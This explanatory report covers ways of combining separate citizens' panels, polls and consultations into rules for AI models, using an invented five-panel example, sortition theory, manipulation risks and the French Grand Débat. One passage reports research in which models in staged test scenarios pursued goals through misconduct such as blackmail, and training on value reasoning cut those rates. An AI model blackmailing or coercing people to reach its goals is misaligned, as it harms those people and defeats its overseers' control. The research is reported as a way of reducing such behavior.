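# Combining many separate public deliberations into guidance for AI behavior

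## What is being combined, and for what purpose

In a public deliberation on AI, ordinary people meet in person or online to discuss how AI systems should behave and to recommend rules for them. Governments, companies and non-profit organizations run these exercises separately, with different participants and often different questions, and each exercise produces its own votes, proposals or report. A developer who wants one set of rules for an AI model, or a government that wants one policy, has to combine these results. The methods for doing so come from voting theory, qualitative research, online platform design and, more recently, work on language models that summarize text. Different methods can give quite different answers from the same material, especially about concerns that only a small part of the public holds.

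### Panels

The best-known deliberating body is the citizens' assembly. According to *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the British think tank Institute for Government, an assembly has about 50 to 150 members. They hear from experts and advocates, discuss the matter in small groups with independent facilitators, and then agree on recommendations, usually over several weekends. Citizens' juries do the same on a smaller scale, averaging 46 people and five meeting days, compared with 85 people and nine days for assemblies. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted 716 deliberative processes of this kind in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023.

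Organizers fill the seats by sortition, or lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that only about 8 to 13% of the people invited typically accept. The final draw therefore includes only people who have the time and the wish to take part.

In a deliberative poll, a format introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of people answers a questionnaire, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups, and is then polled again. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think if it had the same chance to consider the question. On online platforms such as Polis, participants write short opinions and vote on those of others without meeting. Community meetings often don't select participants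 by lottery, so they represent whoever attends, which may be appropriate when a rule affects one community more than others. In this report, a panel is any of these groups whose result has to be combined with the results of others.

### Model specifications

The combined result often feeds into a model specification, a document that states how an AI model should behave and that developers use in training and evaluating the model. OpenAI gathers public views on its Model Spec through work it calls collective alignment. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and treats it as the final authority on how its model Claude should act.

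Some rules in such a document are more binding than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the builders of applications can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. So after a panel votes on the wording of a rule, somebody still has to decide whether it is a hard rule or a default.

Adding a sentence to a specification doesn't change a model until the developer trains the model on it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) starts from Constitutional AI, a method that does this training in two stages. First, the developer trains the model on answers that a model has revised to follow excerpts from the text. Then the developer applies reinforcement learning, using judgments based on the text instead of human ratings to determine which answers are better.

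In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest how much the text contributes. They split Anthropic's constitution into sections and had a model invent users facing ethical dilemmas, draft advice for them, and rewrite that advice to fit the relevant section. They then trained models on the advice and tested them in staged situations where a model could reach its goal through misconduct such as blackmail. The misconduct rate was 19% without the rewriting step and 1% with it. In another experiment, training on examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the rate from 22% to 15%, while examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%.

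These experiments concern one company's models and rules that no public body wrote. Still, if models learn better from reasons than from bare instructions, a panel should hand over its reasons along with any tally of votes, because otherwise the developer must invent them. No text guarantees that a model will behave as written. OpenAI lists several causes of the remaining gap between text and behavior, including training that lags behind the latest text and situations that no training set covers.

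### What panels hand over

Panels report their results as votes, statements and reasoned reports. A vote gives the share of members in favor. A statement is a short proposal, such as a rule for an AI assistant, that people or panels can support or reject. A reasoned report explains why the members reached their conclusions. *Collective decision making*, part of the British charity Involve's standards for assemblies, calls for this rationale and, where relevant, a minority report with dissenting opinions.

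Most real panels mix the forms. According to the news site IO+, the Dutch National Citizens' Climate Council gave its government 23 proposals, 13 of which had more than 75% support. That figure is easy to compare with another panel's, but it leaves out who withheld support and what they objected to. A reasoned report can supply both, but somebody has to read it and judge which parts matter.

Combination happens at two levels. Each panel combines its members' views, and the panels' conclusions are then combined with one another. Nearly all the evidence from AI concerns the first level. For example, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment gathered principles from about a thousand Americans in a single process. Findings about pooling the views of a thousand individuals may not apply to merging the conclusions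 of ten assemblies, because each assembly has already discarded something in reaching them.

### Five panels and three rules

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Five panels of 100 people vote on three possible rules for an AI assistant, and each person may support as many of the rules as they like:

- Q: "describe the main positions on contested political questions"
- R: "never state a view of its own on them"
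- M: "do not reproduce a community's sacred knowledge without its consent"

| Rule | Panels 1 to 3 (each) | Panel 4 | Panel 5 | Supporters among all 500 | Pooled support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 350 | 70% |
| R | 52% | 5% | 5% | 166 | 33.2% |
| M | 20% | 20% | 95% | 175 | 35% |

Pooled support is the share of all participants, across all panels, who support a statement. Statements R and M are harder to judge than Q. R has a majority in three of the five panels, but nine fewer people support it than support M, which has a majority in only one. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns many votes, rankings or panel results into one result, and two simple rules disagree here. Counting supporters ranks M above R, while counting panels with a majority ranks R above M. If a rule requires support from half of all participants, neither statement passes.

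M is a minority concern, held by a small share of all participants, but hardly anyone in panel 5 disagrees with it. That panel could be a meeting in a community that has such knowledge to protect. If each panel passes on only the rules that a majority of its members backed, the record omits the 80 people who backed M in panels 1 to 4. No method of combining the panels can then recover their support, which is evidence that the concern extends beyond one community.

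### Protecting a minority

Panel 5 could ask for M to be included in the specification even though most participants did not vote for it. This is often a modest request, because a specification has room for many rules and adding one need not push out another. But M would then govern the assistant that everybody uses, including the members of panels 1 to 4, four fifths of whom did not support it.

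A veto lets a group keep a rule out but not get one in, so it is of little use to the supporters of M. It matters for R because 95% of the members of panels 4 and 5 did not support that rule. If they actively object to it, a veto would let them stop a rule that three panels had approved. A veto also favors whatever the model does when no rule applies, and the developer, not the public, has usually chosen that default behavior.

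The mildest protection is a recorded dissent, in which the majority's rule stands and the objection stays in the document beside it. Beltoft and colleagues have worked this out in most detail. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined means that the drafters deliberately leave the matter open until the model is in use. A contested provision has a primary wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing, each with a note of who proposed it and why. To keep the contested label rare, anyone who wants it must show that the disagreement survived informed discussion, that it belongs to a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and that it concerns values, so evidence could not resolve it. M would probably qualify. They also want the same body to draft both wordings, because a separate drafter could write the minority's argument badly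 and weaken it without anyone noticing.

With this kind of record, unlike a list of winners, a later revision can adopt the minority wording, as courts sometimes adopt old dissenting opinions, and an auditor can notice if the same constituency loses every time. But the record doesn't settle what a model should do when a user asks for a sacred text. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to training and deployment, where the model might present both positions, follow the primary wording unless a particular deployment selects the other, or defer to a human. A model could therefore still reproduce the text even though the record preserves Panel 5's objection word for word.

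### Openings for manipulation

Manipulation means changing the combined result by misreporting views, adding fake or duplicate participants or panels, or controlling the questions, groupings or summaries. Participants, organizers and whoever runs the aggregation can each do this in different ways.

Participants can vote insincerely or bring in allies, and how much this changes the outcome depends on the aggregation rule. If three members of panel 3 withdraw their support from R, its share there falls from 52% to 49% and R no longer has a majority of panels, but its pooled support falls by only 0.6 of a percentage point. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their own drafting process with artificial participants and found that it held up when half the citizens acted in bad faith, assuming that well-intentioned people filled three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The result depends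 heavily on that assumption, so the process remains vulnerable to bad faith on the committee or among the people who choose it.

Organizers have power before anyone votes. Revel and Pénigaud describe the sponsors and organizing committees of citizens' assemblies as gatekeepers who pick the experts, set the priorities and control the pace. They also observe that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions put to them. When there are several panels, the organizers also decide how many there are and whom each one covers. For example, splitting panel 5 in two would double the number of panels in favor of M without changing anyone's mind.

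Whoever runs the aggregation chooses the rule, sorts people into groups, and writes or commissions the summary. A language model can distort that summary without anyone intending it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on a large collection of public opinions and found that their summaries gave minority positions too little coverage and changed with the order of the opinions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, audited the feature on the social network X that explains posts to readers. They found a pro-life bias in its output on abortion and traced it to specific design decisions. The audit covered social media posts, not panels, but anyone who configures a summarizer for panel reports has similar choices to make.

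Participants' satisfaction is a weak check on any of this. In the experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities, and people consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator even though it did not significantly improve consensus.

### Verdict or evidence

People disagree about whether a combined result is a decision that the developer or government must carry out, or information for those who decide.

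Revel and Pénigaud defend the second view. They argue that a collective judgment made with the help of AI is like a compass rather than a surveyor's fixed reference point, because it suggests directions but does not prescribe a route. Part of their case comes from voting theory, where defensible procedures can produce different results from the same votes. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) construct an example with eleven voters and four candidates. Candidate A beats every rival head to head, B wins if candidates earn points for their place in each voter's ranking, and C wins if the weakest candidate is eliminated each round. If the winner depends on the procedure, it is hard to claim that the result reveals what the people want.

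Counting methods disagree less often in practice than the constructed cases suggest. Flanigan and Volić also report that, across a database of about 3,000 real elections, the head-to-head and elimination methods picked the same winner more than 99% of the time. But in those elections, individuals were choosing among candidates. Opinions that cluster by panel are enough to make R and M change places under two ordinary ways of counting, and such clustering is to be expected when panels come from different communities.

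Revel and Pénigaud's other objections are specific to AI. Voters can see how a count treats them equally, but nobody can verify that a language model treated every comment equally, and the model can't be held accountable for its conclusion as an elected official can. This is a strong argument against binding anyone to a machine-written synthesis, but a much weaker one against applying a published formula to published votes.

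A different worry is that panels do not speak for the public at all. Policy Exchange's *Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), a critical report from a British think tank, found that voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in 58% of cases where a popular vote followed. Defenders of deliberation can reply that assembly members had studied the question and most voters had not, so the vote does not prove the assembly wrong. That reply works for an assembly that offers advice, but it is less convincing for one that claims the authority to bind people who voted against its recommendation.

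Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, treat the matter as one of degree. Their Democracy Levels framework grades how much power an authority, such as an AI company, has handed to a democratic process, and they illustrate it with rules on persuasion by AI:

- L0: the company writes the rules alone.
- L1: a public process recommends, and the company interprets the recommendations as it sees fit.
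- L2: the process writes complete rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under criteria fixed beforehand.
- L3: the rules bind the company, provided they are feasible.
- L4: the company also commits itself in advance to start such a process whenever a stated condition occurs.
- L5: democratic bodies decide when and how the processes themselves take place.

Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums, which were deliberations on AI, at L1. Ireland's practice with its assemblies doesn't fit neatly into any of the steps. According to the Institute for Government, the Irish government may reject a recommendation but has to say why. Ovadya and colleagues don't claim that a higher step is always better. In their view, a process that left its participants uninformed, or that a determined group could capture, should not bind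 anyone. They propose assessing a process's quality, including its robustness to manipulation, before giving it more power, which puts them closer to the compass view than the word "binding" suggests.

Abiri would not be satisfied with a high level of democratic decision-making inside a company. He argues that publishing a constitution makes it transparent but does not give it democratic authorization, and that public institutions should have authority over the principles of AI. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies should not wait for governments, because governments move slowly, AI crosses borders, and some governments are themselves undemocratic.

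How much each protection helps panel 5 also depends on the level. At L1 a recorded dissent may help a lot, because someone at the company can read the whole table, see the 95%, and add M to the specification even though four of the five panels did not approve it. That person can also ignore the dissent. At L3 nobody can do either, and whether M is added depends on an aggregation rule that somebody chose before the votes came in.

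## Setting up separate panels so that their results can be compared

An aggregation rule can only combine what the panels produce, and organizers mostly decide that when they set the panels up. If five panels vote on the same three rules, their results fit in one table, but if each panel chooses its own question, they produce five reports, and somebody has to decide whether a complaint in one matches a proposal in another. Most experience with separate panels comes from climate and internet policy, with only a few exercises on AI.

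### The same meeting in many places

Results are easiest to count when every panel holds the same meeting, with the same materials and questions. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation and its partners did this on June 6, 2015, with World Wide Views on Climate and Energy. The coordinators' report, *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (Bedsted, Mathieu and Leyrit, 2015), gives totals of 97 debates in 76 countries and around 10,000 participants, although its average attendance of 89 people per meeting implies about 8,600.

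Participants received a 32-page booklet in advance. At the meeting, tables of five to eight people watched a video on one of five themes, discussed it with a facilitator and voted anonymously. By the end of the day they had answered 34 questions with fixed response options. Staff counted the votes immediately and posted them on a website, where anyone could compare countries or download the raw data. So the organizers combined individual votes, even though the panels met separately.

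The report's 12 key findings were produced less directly. Partners, outside experts and civil society representatives chose them at a workshop in Copenhagen, and an editorial group then refined them. One finding is that many citizens want to stop exploring for fossil fuels. Across all participants, 45% wanted to stop all exploration, but the share was 72% in Canada and 19% in Russia. In Russia and Iran, more people wanted exploration to continue than to stop. Bedsted and colleagues mention this exception in the text under the heading, but a policymaker who reads only the headings will miss it.

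The panels weren't fully independent. The meetings stretched over 27 hours, from Fiji to Arizona, results went online as they came in, and some hosts showed their participants the results from other countries. A late panel that agreed with an early one may have been following it. The organizers could have removed this doubt by withholding all results until the last meeting ended.

Missions Publiques, a French participation agency that had helped run World Wide Views, applied much the same design to digital policy in October 2020. Missions Publiques' *We, the Internet* states that every country used one method on one day, but *WTI-Global Citizens’ Dialogue Results*, by a local partner, Anka Youth NGO, reports that the more than 70 dialogues were spread over the month. Participants discussed each topic in groups, then filled in questionnaires individually. Participedia, an online catalogue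 of participation projects, lists 5,708 respondents and 3,123 group discussions in its entry *We, the internet* (2020). The number of answers ranged from 3,513 to 4,503, so the percentages leave out at least a fifth of the respondents.

The organizers pooled the questionnaire responses. In Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future*, for example, 76.6% of respondents want the internet's technical community to lead the fight against disinformation. The final report presents the group work beside these figures, as evidence of what people concluded together. The panels used identical materials but were not equally representative or equally confident. According to a second Participedia entry, 39% of participants were under 25, educated people were overrepresented, and participants contributed less on AI than on more familiar topics.

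The exercises closest to a model specification are the Community Forums, deliberative polls that Meta runs with Stanford University. The October 2023 forum asked how chatbots should interact with people and give them advice. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people took part in samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that worked on the forum, explains that participants discussed a prepared series of proposals. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for Stanford.

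Stanford published opinion in each country before and after deliberation, so readers can see where the countries disagreed. But Meta decided how to turn those percentages into a rule for a chatbot. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forums as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders. Later forums covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the most recent forum included 503 people from India and the United States, and Microsoft, Oracle and three other companies joined Meta in it.

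### Community meetings around a central assembly

Organizers can also have one lottery-chosen assembly do the drafting while other people hold community meetings alongside it. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis worked this way. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, by two of the organizers (Mellier and Wilson, 2023), describes how the team chose the core assembly's 100 members. The team used NASA population data to pick 100 points on the map, weighted toward populated areas, and recruited a community organization at each. These organizations found candidates by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street. From these candidates, the team chose a group that reflected the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change. The members deliberated online for 68 hours and wrote a declaration for COP26, the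 UN climate conference in Glasgow.

Anyone else could hold a community assembly using the same learning materials and a do-it-yourself guide. More than 400 organizations registered, but only 1,300 people took part, about three per organization, so many organizations probably never held a meeting. The core assembly's text went straight to the conference, but the community assemblies had no comparable way to submit their results. Mellier and Wilson conclude that a future version needs a clear way to collate and analyze what the community assemblies produce.

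*The Global Climate Assembly*, an independent evaluation by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, contrasts the core assembly with World Wide Views, where nobody deliberated across national borders. The core assembly's members came from 49 countries and worked on one text, so nobody had to merge national votes. But about three quarters of the world's countries had no member. A concern common only in one small community would have reached the declaration only by chance, if the lottery picked somebody who held it or another member took it up.

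The 2026 successor dealt with food and climate. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, 105 people from more than 60 countries met in working groups arranged by time zone and agreed on 22 Calls to Action. The organizers also published thematic reports, called Deep Dives, which present the deliberations alongside lived experience and other participatory work. A local concern may therefore reach readers without becoming one of the 22 Calls to Action. The organizers promise to share and combine insights from local assemblies, but Global Citizens' Assembly's *Local assemblies* describes this only in general terms.

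### Assemblies that set their own agenda

Under the same program, local groups held dozens of assemblies in Brazil and Mozambique in 2025 and 2026, with full control over how they ran them. In São Paulo, young people discussed climate change in terms of local problems with floods and sanitation. Indigenous women leaders mapped differences between regions, and a community of the Afro-Brazilian religion Umbanda discussed food and land in spiritual terms. A standard questionnaire probably would not have drawn out all of this, and a tally probably could not record it. Hosts can publish their findings on a free platform called Assemblis, which makes the reports easier to find, but somebody still has to read and combine them.

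The Citizens' Track is a campaign to use community assemblies in AI governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of new bodies such as the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to create "docking points", places in the official process where they would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations. Connected by Data (2026), the campaign's interim secretariat, was aiming for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next UN dialogue, but in July it had no dedicated budget for the next steps. In September the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for hosts, so its process for bringing local results into a global report was still only a plan.

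Connected by Data is also considering a multilingual data standard for describing participation processes and their outputs. Hosts could then run whatever kind of meeting suited them, as long as they recorded it in a common format. If the record included the question, how the host recruited participants and how many dissented, an analyst could see which results are comparable, but would still have no votes from a panel on questions it never discussed.

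The docking points, which link a panel to institutions, could be too weak or too strong. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) examines why the 2021 assembly had little effect on climate governance. Institutions can ignore a panel that has no link to them, but a panel with very close ties may lose the ability to challenge them. The paper recommends links in several directions, so that institutions and panels respond to each other's reasons.

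### What standard questions leave out

The five panels from the invented example show the drawbacks of each design. Rule M, on sacred knowledge, has 95% support in panel 5 but only 20% elsewhere. If all five panels answer standard questions, M appears in the table only if somebody thought of it beforehand. The World Wide Views organizers consulted partners, industry groups, civil society and climate experts, and tested their questions on focus groups in Japan, the United States, France and Uganda. This is a good way to find confusing questions, but four focus groups are unlikely to raise a concern particular to a community that none of them includes.

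If the panels set their own agendas, panel 5 will certainly raise M. But panels 1 to 4 will probably never vote on it, so M will look like a purely local demand. With a core assembly, whether M is considered depends on who gets a seat or on whether anyone reads the report of panel 5's meeting.

Organizers could avoid most of this by holding two rounds. Panels would first propose statements freely, and every panel would then vote on the combined list. Some World Wide Views hosts held something like the first round by letting participants write their own recommendations, but these were for national policymakers, and panels elsewhere did not vote on them. A second round costs money and gives power to whoever shortens the list.

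Anyone who wants a particular result can benefit from controlling the questions. According to Participedia, the advisory board of We, the Internet, which included Google and Facebook, identified the key topics and agreed on the controversies that participants would discuss. The companies therefore had a say in which disputes about their own industry were put to the public, though this doesn't prove that they steered the dialogues. Outsiders could not tell from the vote counts what had been left out. Publishing the rejected questions, with the reasons for rejecting them, would let outsiders check the selection.

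### How far two panels can differ by chance

Suppose organizers draw two panels of 100 people by simple lottery from a large population, half of which supports a rule. Each panel's result has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 7 points. The panels will therefore differ by 14 points or more roughly one time in twenty.

That makes the majorities for rule R, the ban on political opinions, look fragile. R won 52% in each of panels 1 to 3. Even if 52% of the population those panels were drawn from supported R, a new panel of 100 would give it a majority only about 62% of the time, and three new panels would all do so less than a quarter of the time. If the decision is made by counting panels with a majority, the verdict on R therefore depends partly on luck. Chance can't explain the result for M, because a gap of 75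 points is about 16 times its standard error.

The calculation covers only chance differences in who is selected. During discussion, a persuasive member or a poor facilitator can sway a whole table, which will probably make the panels' results differ more. To test this directly, organizers could draw two panels from one pool of volunteers, give them the same question and keep them from hearing about each other. World Wide Views came close to this in France, where several regions held separate debates with identical materials. But people in Auvergne and on the Indian Ocean island of La Réunion may hold different views, so a difference between their panels could reflect regional opinion as well as chance. Anyone planning hundreds of assemblies could run a proper test at little extra cost by randomly drawing the members of a few of them from the same pool.

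Theorists have studied the related problem of how much worse a panel's decision can be than the whole population's. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) place people and options in an abstract space where distance measures disagreement. An option's social cost is its total distance from everyone in the population, and they assume that a panel picks the option with the lowest total distance from its own members. The distortion of a lottery for selecting the panel is the worst-case ratio of the expected social cost of the panel's choice to the lowest possible social cost, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

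For any lottery that gives each of n people the same chance of one of k seats, they prove that distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n. The argument has four steps:

1. The panel's members are, in total, at least as close to their own choice as to the population's best option.
2. People outside the panel may lose from the panel's choice, but each loses at most the distance between the two options.
3. That distance is at most twice the members' average distance from the best option, because every member is a link between the two options and step 1 limits how far away the panel's choice can be.
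4. In an equal lottery, the members' expected average distance from the best option equals the population's average. The expected loss is therefore at most 2(n − k)/n times the lowest possible social cost, and adding this to 1 gives the bound.

In a large country the bound is practically 3, which is not very reassuring. It is tight, but the worst case needs an enormous number of options. With a fixed list of m options and a uniform lottery, in which every possible panel is equally likely, a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² brings distortion down to 1 + ε, whatever the population size. By the constants in the proof, 339 people are enough to guarantee a distortion of 1.5 with three options, and 456 are enough with thirty. Lengthening the list of statements therefore adds far fewer people to the panel than making the result much more precise.

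These are worst-case guarantees, and real panels may do much better. When Caragiannis and colleagues simulated panels with survey data from Austria and the United States, distortion fell quickly toward 1. But they measured distance by traits such as sex and education, and used the people themselves as the options, so we can infer little from the simulation about how closely real panels would agree on a rule for AI.

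A uniform lottery that does well on average can still, with tiny probability, fill every seat from a small group with unusual views. Caragiannis and colleagues show that with at least three seats, a method called Fair Greedy Capture never draws a panel with a distortion above 127. To fill k seats from a population of n, it finds the tightest cluster of about n/k people, seats one of them at random, sets the rest of the cluster aside and repeats. The bound is very weak in practice, but the corresponding figure for a uniform lottery grows with the population. The method also requires knowing everyone's views, which organizers can only approximate from traits.

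*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a uniform lottery is to produce an outlier panel. A panel is an outlier if its choice is more than T times as far from the best option as people are on average, for any fixed T above 2. Keeping the probability of an outlier below δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) members, so halving the risk takes only a constant number of extra seats. If two panels both avoid being outliers, their choices are at most 2T times the average person's distance from the best option apart, which loosely limits how much parallel panels can differ. When a panel has to divide a budget among m projects, the required size grows in proportion to m, much faster than for a fixed list of options.

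Both results assume that everyone the lottery picks takes part. In reality, most people decline the invitation, and quotas correct only for the traits that organizers measure. If people who distrust AI companies tend to decline, every panel will have too few of them. The panels may then agree closely with each other and still misrepresent the public's views.

Low distortion doesn't protect a minority either, because distortion depends on total distance, and a panel can get a perfect score while ignoring M. Having several panels does make a minority more likely to get at least one seat. A community that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting no seat on a uniformly drawn panel of 100, but less than a 1% chance of getting no seat on any of five such panels. It will still be a tiny minority on nearly every panel where it has a seat.

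### Manipulating who takes part

When organizers work through local hosts, one biased host can seriously distort a panel's results. In the 2021 Global Assembly, hosts found the candidates, translated the learning materials and interpreted live during discussions, so a single host could affect both who was available for selection and what the selected person understood. A central draw limited the hosts' power over selection, but it could choose only from the candidates they had found.

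World Wide Views looked for unbiased partners, trained their project managers and set demographic targets, and Missions Publiques reviewed every partner's recruitment plan for We, the Internet. The evidence that these measures work is thin. Bedsted and colleagues conclude from the partners' own reports that the partners followed the guidelines, with some local variation. The sponsor can also matter. The French government, host of the 2015 climate negotiations, gave financial support to 61 countries, and its embassies helped find many of the local organizers. Critics could question the votes even if nobody had tilted them, and they would certainly do so if an AI company chose and paid the hosts. An outside interpreter checking a random sample of recordings would be a stronger safeguard than approving a plan in advance.

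If anyone can hold an assembly, a campaign could hold twenty meetings of ten supporters each. These would outvote five panels of 100 if the rule counts panels, but not if it counts distinct participants. A register of hosts and participants would reveal people who attend twice, but it might frighten people away in authoritarian countries, where the Global Assembly also worked. Even an accurate register can't make volunteers representative of the public, so it seems safest to take concerns and reasons from self-selected assemblies and measure support for them in panels chosen by lottery.

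Volunteers can manipulate lotteries because organizers usually rely on them to report their own age, education or political leaning. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) examines the algorithms that select panelists to fill quotas for these traits. Under Leximin, which raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, volunteers who guess which traits are scarce can claim them and sometimes guarantee themselves a seat. Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which reduces the benefit of lying but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

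Their alternative, Goldilocks, penalizes both extremes. It minimizes

max/avg + γ × avg/min,

where max, avg and min are the highest, average and lowest chances of selection among the volunteers, and γ sets how much the lowest chance matters. With γ = 1, a group of c liars in a pool of n volunteers can raise a member's chance by an amount in the order of √c/n at most, so a larger pool reduces the reward for lying. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to Leximin's lowest chance and Minimax's highest chance at the same time. Organizers can also make the draw public by publishing a list of typically 1,000 possible panels and picking one of them live.

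The guarantee is strong only if the pool contains many people with each combination of traits, and a small minority may have too few volunteers for that. Suppose the quota reserves five seats for panel 5's community and exactly five of its members volunteer. If an outsider also volunteers and claims to be a member, and the lottery treats all six alike, the outsider has a five-in-six chance of taking a real member's seat. No selection algorithm can prevent this. The community could vouch for its own members, but that would give its leaders a veto over who speaks for it.

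An equal lottery gives fake volunteers the same chance of selection as real ones. If 250 AI-generated applicants join 1,000 real ones, they will take about 20 of 100 seats on average, and more if their operator gives them traits that the quotas need. Goldilocks limits what a volunteer can gain by lying about traits, but it doesn't check whether the volunteer is a real person. Platforms where people only type and vote are the most exposed, since a language model can do both.

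Organizers can make this much harder by sending single-use invitation codes to addresses they have drawn themselves, or by having someone meet each member in person, as the Global Assembly's hosts did at people's doors. The case for these checks is based on reasoning rather than on tests with real data, which Baharav and Flanigan could run for their algorithm. The checks also put minorities at a disadvantage, because people without a fixed address or identity papers are the most likely to fail them.

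## Written synthesis by people and by language models

Organizers can count votes directly if panels have voted on the same questions, but if panels have written reports, someone first has to turn them into a common list of statements. Qualitative researchers have methods for doing this by hand, governments have used both software and staff for national consultations, and language models can now draft a synthesis of a thousand comments in one pass.

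### From reports to a list of statements

Suppose the report from panel 5 of the invented example contains this passage: "Collectors recorded our funeral songs without asking. The assistant should not recite them to anyone who types a request." An analyst would work through six steps:

1. Extract the claim together with its reason. Here the claim is that the assistant should not recite the songs, and the reason is that the community never agreed to the recording. The analyst also notes the panel, the page and the level of support, if the report gives it.
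2. Code the passage by attaching short labels, such as "sacred songs" and "community consent".
3. Group similar codes from all the panels.
4. Merge near-duplicates, so that the list doesn't contain the same proposal five times.
5. Draft a statement for each remaining proposal, such as rule M, "do not reproduce a community's sacred knowledge without its consent".
6. Send the drafts back to the panels and ask whether the wording still expresses what they meant.

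M is most at risk in step 4. Suppose panel 2 asked the assistant not to quote people's private letters without permission. An analyst might merge this with panel 5's request about funeral songs into "do not reproduce material without the owner's permission". But a funeral song may have no single owner, and the collector may own the recording, so the merged rule could allow what panel 5 wanted to prevent. Before merging two statements, the analyst can ask whether a reasonable person might support one and oppose the other. If so, the analyst should keep both on the list.

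The number of reports that mention a claim is also a poor measure of its support. Rule R, the ban on political opinions, could easily appear in more reports than M despite having fewer supporters. A synthesis can establish what people said and why, but organizers still need votes to find out how many people agree.

### Two methods from qualitative research

Researchers who review interview studies have a similar problem, because each study has its own conclusions and vocabulary. James Thomas and Angela Harden described one solution, thematic synthesis, in 2008. Reviewers code the findings of every study line by line and group the codes into descriptive themes that stay close to the original texts. They then develop analytical themes that go beyond those texts to answer their own question.

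Line-by-line coding would almost certainly pick up M, since it doesn't depend on how many panels raised a point. A descriptive theme might be "communities want control over their sacred knowledge", which is still close to M. An analytical theme might be "people want AI to ask before it takes". That might capture what several panels have in common, but it is too vague to serve as a rule for a model. For a model specification, it seems better to draft statements from the descriptive themes and use the analytical themes to explain those statements.

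In meta-ethnography, which George Noblit and Dwight Hare introduced in 1988, reviewers pay more attention to disagreement. They "translate" the studies into one another by restating the main concepts of one in the terms of another to see how they relate. If the concepts largely match, the reviewers combine them in a reciprocal synthesis. If the concepts describe different parts of something larger, the reviewers build a line of argument from them. If the concepts contradict each other, the reviewers write a refutational synthesis, in which they set out the contradiction and try to explain it.

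Suppose panel 1 argued that anything in a public library should be available to everyone, while panel 5 held that publishing a song without consent doesn't make it public. A refutational entry would give both arguments, name the panels and explain that they disagree about who has the right to release a text. Whoever drafts the specification would then know what the dispute is about, which the figures of 20% and 95% don't show.

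This step needs reasons on both sides. Most members of panels 1 to 4 didn't support M, but if their reports don't include their reasons, the analyst has no counterargument to translate and should record that none was given. Many of those members may never have thought about sacred knowledge.

Both methods leave much to the analyst's judgment, so an analyst who wants to hide M can put it under a broad label. Having two people code the same reports separately and compare their results would make this harder, and would also catch honest mistakes.

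### The Grand Débat

The largest well-documented attempt at written synthesis is France's Grand Débat National, which President Emmanuel Macron announced in January 2019 after two months of Yellow Vest protests. It produced 10,452 local meetings, 16,000 registers of handwritten complaints and 1,932,881 online contributions (Courant, 2019, *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National*). It also included lottery-chosen assemblies in the regions and overseas territories (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Most of the published criticism, however, concerns the online questionnaire, which pooled the answers of individuals.

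The polling company OpinionWay analyzed the questionnaire. Its account, *Big Data Big Debate* (ESOMAR Foundation), gives a lower total of 1,363,852 contributions, containing more than five million written answers, and says the company had two and a half weeks to deliver the results. Software picked out names and recurring concepts, and staff decided which concepts mattered and corrected them. The software ran again to reduce the number of unclassified answers. For each open question, the official synthesis listed categories with the percentage of answers in each.

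Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*, tried and failed to reproduce those percentages. They kept the official categories and assigned answers to them using four standard ways of representing text as numbers. On a question about whom people trust to represent them, the official synthesis put 3.8% of answers in a category on voting and elections, while the four methods put between 22% and 31% there. The four methods also gave different results from one another and assigned many answers to several categories at once, so the gap doesn't show that the official figure was wrong.

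Their hand counts are stronger evidence. One question in the section on ecology asked who should propose alternative solutions to people. The official synthesis put 43.4% of the answers under public bodies, but Bellet and colleagues got 54.5% when they classified the answers themselves, a difference of roughly 15,000 answers. They also found that about 7,000 people, 4.5% of respondents, had answered that individuals should find solutions themselves. The official synthesis left this view out because it had no category for it, though it had categories for less common views. For each question, a further 15 to 30% of answers were deemed unclassifiable, and these could include original ideas as well as angry outbursts.

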